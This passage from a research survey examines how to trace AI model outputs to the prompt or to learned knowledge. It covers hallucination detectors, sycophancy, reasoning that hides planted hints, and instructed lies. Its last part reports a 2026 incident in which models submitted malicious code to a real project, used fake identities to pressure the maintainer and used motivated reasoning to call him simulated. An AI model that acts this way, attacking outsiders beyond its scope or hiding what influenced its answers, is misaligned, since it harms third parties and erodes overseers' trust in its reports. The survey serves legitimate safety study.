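Lee and colleagues then trained models on false facts. Models whose training examples included a document containing the facts memorised them less strongly, and kept more of their original knowledge, than models trained without documents. Whether a fact enters the weights therefore depends partly on how the training examples present it. This is another reason to be careful about using fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining.

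### Lookback Lens

Two widely cited detectors look for answers that depart from a correct document in the prompt. The extra content presumably came from the model's weights, but the researchers labelled only whether the document supported it.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measure how much attention a model pays to the supplied context and how much to its own answer so far. For each attention head, they calculate

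$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

$\bar{A}_{\text{context}}$ is the average attention weight on each context token, and $\bar{A}_{\text{new}}$ is the average attention weight on each answer token. A linear classifier combines the ratios from all heads.

Because the ratio uses averages, it depends on length. Suppose a head always gives 60% of its attention to 1,000 context tokens and 40% to the answer. After 10 answer tokens, the average attention per token is 0.0006 for the context and 0.04 for the answer, so the ratio is 0.015. After 100 answer tokens, the answer's average is 0.004 and the ratio is 0.13, almost nine times as high, although the division of attention hasn't changed.

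The researchers trained the classifier on Llama-2-7B-Chat's news summaries and answers to questions, in which GPT-4o had marked the hallucinated parts. Its AUC was 91.2 on question answering and 88.8 on summaries. When they trained it on one task and tested it on the other, its AUC was 85.3 for summaries and 82.0 for question answering. A classifier trained on ordinary activations did about as well, with AUCs of 83.6 and 84.7.

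These tests gave the classifier the start and end of each stretch of text, hallucinated or not. When it classified consecutive groups of eight tokens instead, its AUC on the new task fell to about 66. A classifier trained on the smaller Llama model also transferred to a 13-billion-parameter version, but the AUC for eight-token groups was only about 60.

Even so, the ratios were useful for choosing between alternatives. The model generated eight candidate continuations at a time, and the researchers kept the one that the classifier rated least likely to be a hallucination. On 1,000 news articles, this reduced the number of summaries with hallucinations from 510 to 414.

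### ReDeEP

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) measures use of the document and use of the weights separately. The External Context Score measures use of the document. For each attention head, it takes the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention and averages their final-layer vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the current token's vector, so it is high if the output resembles the text the head attended to.

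The Parametric Knowledge Score measures how much a layer's feed-forward block, where many researchers believe factual knowledge is stored, changes the prediction. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the token probabilities computed from the layer's vector before the block and those computed after it.

Sun and colleagues compared truthful and hallucinated answers by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The context score was higher for truthful answers in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and the parametric score was higher for hallucinated answers in the later layers. They also disturbed the attention heads associated with hallucination and amplified the feed-forward blocks associated with it. This changed the loss on truthful answers more than doing the same to other heads and blocks. These components therefore matter for truthful answers, but the experiment doesn't show that the feed-forward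 blocks supplied the false content in the hallucinated ones.

A feed-forward block can also change a prediction by processing information from the prompt, as it can in ALTI-Logit. Sun and colleagues call their scores proxies. Another reason for caution is an earlier study by Augenstein's group, described in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026). In that study, removing most feed-forward neurons had little effect on the predictions, which contradicts the idea that most of a model's knowledge is located in those neurons.

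### Whether the signals generalise

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.73 for both ReDeEP and Lookback Lens on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents. Replacing Lookback Lens's linear classifier with a model that processes the same attention ratios in sequence raised the AUC to 0.838, so Lookback Lens leaves some of the information in the ratios unused.

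A detector can identify hallucinations without the activations of the model that wrote the text. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), a separate model reads the document and the finished answer, and a classifier uses this reader's activations to detect hallucinations. With each of seven readers, the method had a higher AUC on RAGTruth than ReDeEP. The reader's activations can't show what caused the original model to write the answer, so detecting hallucinations well isn't evidence that a method has identified the source.

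Some signals depend on which model wrote the text. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests ReDeEP on a new dataset and suggests that the parametric score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama is less informative for text by other models. Varied training data also helped in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where a detector trained on the several tasks in RAGTruth transferred better than detectors trained on a single task.

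In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. These errors are more common late in a description. Ranking objects only by how late they appeared gave an average AUC of 79.7 across six models, nearly as high as the 81.3 of the best detector based on internal signals.

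To test whether the detectors were relying on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object and measured how much its hallucination score fell. They then replaced those sentences with neutral text, which removed their content but left the object in about the same position. For two attention-based detectors, the change in position explained 93% and 98% of the fall. One of them adds up the attention paid to earlier output, which is similar to one of the two quantities compared in the lookback ratio. With a prompt that made hallucinations occur earlier, detectors that relied on position performed close to chance.

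This finding may not apply to Lookback Lens, which combines many heads and works on text. But its ratio also changes with position, so a fair test should compare it with a detector that uses only position.

Language can also affect these signals. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained detectors on the activations, attention and token probabilities of six models answering questions in English or Arabic. Every model's detector did worse in the language it was not trained on. The drop was smaller for some multilingual models than for models designed mainly for Arabic.

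### When the prompt contradicts the model's knowledge

If the prompt and the weights support different answers, the model's answer is good evidence of which source it came from. Suppose a model correctly names Gus Trikonis as the director of an obscure film, and a prompt then states that the director was David Nutter. If the model now answers "David Nutter", the name almost certainly came from the prompt.

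In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 questions of this kind. Each false sentence gave an answer of the right type, such as another director, but some of these answers were implausible. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. In one condition, the model saw the false sentence and the question. In another, the model first answered the question, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was prompted to use its own knowledge instead of the document. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. Facts are classed as obscure or well known by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

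| Model | Sentence alone | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Most models almost always followed a single false sentence. They followed it less often after giving their own answer, especially when the fact was well known. The instruction made the largest difference for Claude, GPT and Gemini. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time.

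Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to abandon. These results therefore don't show that the models abandoned knowledge in 99% of cases. In a related test, Llama followed the false sentence for 83% of the questions it had originally answered wrongly and 57% of those it had answered correctly.

The condition with an earlier answer also mixes the two sources, because the model's own answer is already in the prompt when it sees the false sentence. If the model repeats that answer, it may be drawing on its weights, copying its previous message, or both. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence less often when its earlier answer appeared as its own turn (84%) than when the user merely told it what it had said (98%).

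Older studies seem to disagree about whether models rely more on the input or on their training. According to Jeripity Venkata, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models answered from their training 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that they followed the document 96% of the time. The 2021 study replaced names in existing passages, which could leave details that still fitted the original name. The 2024 study used newly written passages without such inconsistencies. Jeripity Venkata thinks this explains the difference, but he didn't test it directly, and the two studies also used different models.

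Even an irrelevant document can change which source a model uses. In a study by Cheng and colleagues that Jeripity Venkata cites, adding irrelevant text made models disregard their learned knowledge in over 60% of cases. Deleting a passage can therefore make a model answer from memory again, even if the passage says nothing about the subject. An auditor who saw the answer change could wrongly conclude that the passage had supplied the original answer.

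The type of fact also matters. Augenstein reports that models more readily accept false statements about facts that never change than new information about facts that do, such as who holds an office. A system that retrieves current documents should do the opposite. Her group also compared artificial conflicts with real documents used to check claims. The real documents rarely conflicted with the model's knowledge, and models rejected the context less often than the artificial tests suggest. In ordinary use, then, a reader will seldom be able to identify an answer's source from a contradiction with either the prompt or what the model learned.

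## Deceptive answers whose content comes from the prompt

A low source share is a useful warning in translation, so an auditor might hope that a low share for the prompt would reveal a deceptive answer from a general-purpose model. It often won't, because the warning depends on conditions that suit translation:

- The input determines the right output. A German sentence has only a limited number of good English translations.
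- Departing from the input is the error that the detector is supposed to find.
- A model that makes this error uses the input less.

The last condition can't be relied on even in translation, because Xu and colleagues found slightly more source contribution in the hallucinations they provoked by altering the source. With open-ended requests, all of these conditions can fail.

A request for a poem about the sea determines very few of the poem's words. The model supplies the rest, so a low contribution from the prompt is normal in a harmless poem. Translations can be checked for added insults by looking for toxic output from non-toxic input. This check has no general equivalent for poems because the model adds nearly every word.

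A summary can be misleading even if all of its content comes from the input. Suppose a report on a drug trial states that 60 of 100 patients improved and 9 developed liver damage. A summary that mentions only the improvement is deceptive, but a deletion test would correctly trace all of it to the report. The test can't detect the omission because the missing sentence has no tokens to score. ALTI+ had the same problem with omissions in translation. *DECOR* (2026) therefore splits a response into small units and checks each one for several kinds of distortion, regardless of where the content came from.

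Flattering agreement can depend on the prompt even more directly. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, the false claim comes from the prompt. A detector that flags answers with low prompt shares would tend to flag the poem and miss both the summary and the false agreement.

### Attribution scores for sycophantic answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people who are wrong. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) applied input attribution to it. They gave five 8-billion-parameter models multiple-choice questions, along with a fictional expert's credentials and the expert's claim that a wrong answer was correct. They called an answer sycophantic if it matched the claim and resistant if it was correct.

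They scored the tokens with integrated gradients. This method moves in small steps from a neutral input $x'$ to the real input $x$ and adds up how strongly the output responds along the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

*F* is the logit of the answer the model chose, and *i* is one coordinate of a token's vector. A token's score is the sum over its coordinates. The Authority Share Index is the expert text's share of the total positive score across the expert text and the question. If the positive scores total 6 for the expert text and 4 for the question, the index is 0.6.

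The index was higher for sycophantic than for resistant answers in 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. In four of the five models, the expert's claim also made up a larger part of the authority share in sycophantic answers than in resistant ones, and the credentials made up a smaller part.

Part of this difference follows from the definitions. A sycophantic answer is the letter the expert named, so the letter in the claim can directly favour it, whereas a resistant answer is always a different letter. The index also only compares two parts of the prompt, so it can't measure how much came from the model's weights. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that low use of the prompt is a sign of a sycophantic answer.

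Nguyen and colleagues then used the highest-scoring tokens to calculate an adjustment to the models' activations. In the best case, sycophantic answers fell from 96% to 25%. In each model's best layout, four of the five ended between 24% and 26%, about the rate that random guessing among four letters would produce. The adjustment may have removed the models' deference or damaged their ability to answer. An increase in correct answers would be better evidence of success.

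Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, provide stronger causal evidence. They selected questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after a user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied the activations at the last prompt token from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. With Δ as the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, they measured how far this restored the original answer:

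$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after copying, the recovery is 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery began to rise around layer 12. As a control, the researchers removed the opinion and swapped the letters of two answers, so that the model's letter changed for a legitimate reason. Recovery then began to rise only at layer 17. The opinion had therefore reached the last token before the model retrieved an answer. A few early attention heads carried it, and switching them off removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same for questions without answer letters. In the Mistral and Gemma models, more heads contributed to the effect.

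When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the correct answer. The question caused the change but didn't supply the new answer, so the content of a sycophantic answer doesn't always come from the user.

### Planted hints

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor could use it to learn what influenced the answer, but only if that influence appears in the text. Researchers test whether it does by asking the same question with and without a hint. If the answer changes to the one in the hint, they check whether the chain of thought includes the hint as a reason for the change.

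*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an influential version of this test from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed this 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a related test, training increased the models' use of hints, but they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

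Young repeated the main experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The table covers the five written hints, each used in 5,976 runs. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other looked for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Answers changed to match | Admitted, according to Sonnet | Admitted, according to keywords and other models |
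|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Answer expected by an automatic grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Opinion of a Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |

The written hints changed about 34% of answers. Sonnet classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to position A, changed only 186 answers.

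These rates depend heavily on what counts as an admission. The keyword method accepts any mention of the professor's belief, even if the model then gives another reason for its answer. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found an admission rate of 74.8%, far above the earlier 39%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition or an updated model could explain the gap.

The final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning did. By a rough keyword count, it appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short answer has little room for an explanation, so the omission needn't be deliberate concealment. But a user who saw only the final answer usually wouldn't learn about the hint.

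In these experiments, the wrong answer comes from a hint in the input, while the justification, which doesn't mention the hint, comes from the model. A perfect attribution method would correctly attribute much of the answer to the hint. To find the concealment, an auditor would also have to read the reasoning and notice that the hint is missing.

The hint may not have caused all of the changed answers, since any extra text can change a model's answer and Young did not use irrelevant text as a control. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so a model is unlikely to arrive at the hinted wrong answer by chance.

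A model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer even when no one has planted a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard questions that the researchers had not altered.

### Prompt dependence and missing admissions

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measured whether an answer depends more on the prompt or on the written reasoning. For each token *t*, they calculated $g_t$, the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token's vector. They added these sizes up separately for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. With *G* for each total, the prompt's share is

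$$\frac{G_{\text{prompt}}}{G_{\text{prompt}} + G_{\text{reasoning}} + G_{\text{answer}}}$$ They compared two models on questions for which a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B admitted the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The prompt's share was higher in the DeepSeek model, which admitted the hint less often.

This is the opposite of the warning sign in translation. A direct path from prompt to answer makes sense here, because a model that takes the answer from the hint needs its reasoning less. But two models can differ for many reasons, and the comparison doesn't show that the measure can identify individual deceptive answers.

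Where a cue appears in the prompt may also matter. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The prompt also contained information about the user's preferences, either in the user's message or in a tool result. This information either stated the preference outright or implied it through material such as emails.

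The researchers looked at answers that matched the preference and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when the information came from a tool and when they had to infer the preference. To measure unadmitted matches among all eligible answers, the researchers calculated

$$\text{unadmitted rate} = \text{match rate} \times (1 - \text{admission rate})$$

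If half of the answers match and the reasoning contains an admission of tailoring in 60% of those, the unadmitted rate is 20% of all answers. The measured rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. A system prompt that told models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap in seven models but widened it in four.

Some of these matches may be coincidences, and in those cases the model had no influence to disclose. Averaged over the models, answers matched the preference in only 43% to 58% of cases. The preferences favoured each side equally often, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match half the time. Gema and colleagues excluded questions on which the model took a firm position without the cue, which reduces the number of coincidental matches but may not eliminate them.

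### Lies told on instruction

No published study appears to have compared how much of a lie comes from the input with how much of an honest answer does. The closest evidence is in *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), which studied prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?"

In Llama-3.1-8B, much of the computation involved in lying took place at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. These tokens drew information from the subject of the question around layer 10, and from the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. Blocking attention to either one made the model lie less successfully. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate at which the model gave wrong answers without being told to lie.

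In these lies, the prompt supplies the subject and the instruction to lie, while the model supplies the wrong city. When the model agrees with a user to flatter them, the prompt also supplies the false answer. A single share attributed to the whole prompt would not distinguish supplying the false answer from supplying only the subject and instruction. The experiment also provides little evidence about lies that nobody requested.

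*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that some instructions to state falsehoods changed token probabilities, but in different directions for different models, so the model's own uncertainty is not a simple test for deception. Probes trained to recognise deception are another option, discussed below with audits.

### Attribution graphs

ALTI-Logit can show that a feed-forward block raised a word's logit, but not what happened inside the block. Attribution graphs try to trace that part of the computation too. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025), and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a later software library for building such graphs, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

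Single neurons are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a replacement for the feed-forward blocks, built from units called features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For layer ℓ, the replacement computes

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

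Here $x^{\ell}$ is the vector entering the layer, $a^{\ell}$ contains the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is an estimate of the original block's output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the estimate's error and penalises active features to keep their number small. The original attention layers stay in place.

A graph explains one output token for one prompt. It has four kinds of nodes:

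- **Prompt tokens**
- **Features** that are active on this prompt
- **Error nodes**, which hold the difference between the original block's output and the estimate
- **Possible output tokens**, with their logits

The strength of an edge from a feature *s* to another node *t* is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the feature's activation times the weight of its connection to *t*. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 1.5, giving an edge strength of 3. If a "say a capital" feature adds 2 and an error node adds 1, the total input is 6, and half of it comes from "Texas". The inputs add up like this because the researchers hold attention weights and normalisation fixed at their values for this prompt.

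The Texas feature comes from a real case in which a model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph leads from "Dallas" to features for Texas, a word that isn't in the prompt, and from there to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph shows a learned fact at the point where the model uses it, which dividing credit among the prompt tokens can't do, but it doesn't measure the total share of the answer that comes from the weights.

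### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to do a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5. The model had no calculator and couldn't work out the cosine directly. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives the user's answer when multiplied by 5.

The graph showed that the model worked backward from the user's suggested answer, although its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. Features for the suggested "4" and the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into a feature for dividing 4 by 5, which led to "0.8". Suppressing these features made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its steps to reach the new one. In a comparison case, the model could calculate the square root of 0.64 itself,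 and a wrong suggestion didn't change its final answer.

In another version without a hint, the model still wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed no sign of any calculation, and the number was apparently a guess. Both explanations misrepresent how the model got its answer, but an auditor can trace the number to the user only in the version with the hint.

The graph doesn't explain why the model used the hint. That depends on where the model attends, which the method takes as given. The heads that Chen and colleagues found may be part of the explanation, but that study covered other models and simpler questions.

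### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

In a second case, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it said it couldn't find a record of him. The graph shows a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when the model responds as an assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model made up an answer, naming a seemingly random sport.

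The same mechanism helps explain a naturally occurring error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. His familiar name weakly activated the known-answer features. Suppressing these features eventually made the model decline to answer.

In this case, the model produced the false paper title in response to a name in the prompt. Dividing credit for the answer among the input tokens could give "Karpathy" a large share without showing that the model had mistaken a familiar name for a known answer. The answer also looks more like a wrong guess than a lie, since the graph shows no sign that the model knew the title was wrong.

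The account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. Many interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect.

### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

No single number measures how much of a computation a graph misses. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model for a small 18-layer model without correcting the replacement's errors. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test left out tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier text could be higher.

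Adding error nodes makes the replacement's outputs exactly match the original model's for the prompt under study, but nothing leads into an error node, so the researchers can't trace an important path that starts at one back to the prompt. An exact match also doesn't guarantee that the replacement produces the output the same way the original does, so they test the graphs by changing features in the original model.

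A full graph can have millions of edges. Removing the less important parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain 20% less of the behaviour. Even with these smaller graphs, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successful cases. In the cosine example, they also had a clear idea of what they might find, which an auditor facing an unexplained answer may not have.

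They warn that the method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety. A graph that traces a false answer to a user's hint can be good evidence that the answer came from the hint, especially if suppressing the features in the graph changes the answer. A graph with no sign of deception is only weak evidence that the answer was honest.

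## Replaying harmful episodes with edited prompts

An attribution graph explains one token, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before it does something harmful. To find out what led to the harmful step, researchers can return to an earlier point in the record, change part of the model's input, and run the model from there many times. They measure how often the model still does harm when it generates new steps, whereas deletion-based scores measure how removing a passage changes the probability of a fixed response.

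### The replay design

A replay needs the full record of the episode, including the system prompt, all messages, the tool results and the model's own earlier output. The researchers then work in three steps:

1. Run the model many times from a point shortly before the harmful action, without changing anything. This gives a baseline rate.
2. Change one element of the input, such as a fact about the target, and measure the rate again.
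3. Restore the original input and let a different model continue from the same point.

Repeating an agent's tool calls could do real damage, so researchers have a simulator, usually another language model, write plausible tool results instead.

Many runs are necessary because the model samples its tokens at random. Even 25 runs give only a rough estimate. If a model does harm in 3 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

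You often can't turn the results into a statement such as "the prompt was 60% responsible". The following example, with invented rates of harmful behaviour, shows why.

| | Original prompt | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 10% |
| Model B | 10% | 5% |

Model B with the edited prompt does harm 5% of the time, and model A with the original prompt does harm 80% of the time. How much of this 75-point difference we attribute to the prompt and how much to the model depends on which we change first. If we start with model B and restore the original prompt first, the rate rises from 5% to 10%, and switching to model A then raises it to 80%, so we attribute 5 points to the prompt and 70 to the model. If we switch to model A first, the rate also rises to 10%, but restoring the prompt then raises it to 80%, so we attribute 70 points to the prompt and 5 to the model.

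Neither order is more correct. Averaging them, as Shapley values do, gives 37.5 points each, but no single change in the table has an effect of that size. The problem is that the prompt matters much more for one model than for the other. The difference between the two effects is called the interaction:

$$(80 - 10) - (10 - 5) = 65$$

The 75 points can be divided in a unique way only if the interaction is zero. For example, if the rates were 80% and 70% for model A and 15% and 5% for model B, the prompt would account for 10 points in either order.

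The individual comparisons are still meaningful when there is an interaction. In the table, editing the prompt reduces model A's rate from 80% to 10%, and so does replacing model A with model B. Someone who wants to reduce the behaviour can do either.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

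Several features of the test made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty task prompt also led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the model also acted this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

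Another possible explanation is that the model mistook its targets for characters in the exercise, since it had called them "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by correcting the mistake. During long tasks, the software around a model regularly replaces the transcript with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers made such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and replaced wording that described real people as simulated with neutral wording.

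They then added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran nine versions, from no clarifications to all 16, 25 times each for up to 50 turns. A run counted as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. But the clarifications did change its answers when the researchers asked it directly about the attack. After about four, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

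This is strong evidence that the attacks in the replay did not depend on a mistake about who the target was. It also shows that an auditor can't reliably predict what a model will do during a task from its answer to a direct question. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they didn't have details of the training.

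A direct prohibition had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They find even three concerning, but the fall from 25 to 3 also helps explain what caused the behaviour, because it shows that the input could still prevent most attacks.

The replay began after Mythos 5 had chosen its plan, and the summary still described that plan. The replay therefore can't show what the model would have done if it had known from the start that the maintainer was a real outsider.

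### Arguments for believing the target is simulated

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models whether the maintainer was real and examined the reasons in their answers. They listed 15 arguments that they considered clearly invalid. One of the most common was that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the organisers because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't support this conclusion.

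Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than the other models, including less capable ones from Anthropic. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing the task influences what the model concludes. This pattern is good evidence of bias, but the replay suggests that the attack didn't depend on the arguments, since the model also attacked when it would have said the target was real.

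Depending on the model, harm to real people came up in the written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked.

### Other models in the same situation

The researchers also gave the same summary to different models. In the main comparison of seven, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently continued the attack in situations where they would have said that it harmed real people. Only Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never continued. All seven faced the same situation, so the difference must come from the models.

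The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was specific to this incident. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning for stopping in the other runs.

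| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

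Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same rate, but probably for different reasons. If an attack were easier, GPT-5.5 might attempt it, while Opus 5.5 might still refuse. A rate measured in one situation is therefore a poor guide to a model's behaviour in another unless the reason for it also applies there. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

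Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never attempted delivery in these scenarios, but they often continued the attack in the replay. One reason is that preparations also counted as continuing the attack in the replay. Another may be that the models were taking over an attack Mythos 5 had already begun, which could itself make a model more likely to do harm.

### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's study, reports that in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

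According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models do better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. AISI believes it can't settle this with its own data.

### Which edits change behaviour

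By September 2026, Anthropic had published an assessment of four other incidents. In each, a Claude model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error connected it to real systems, which it then attacked. Replays of these incidents help show which kinds of edit make a difference.

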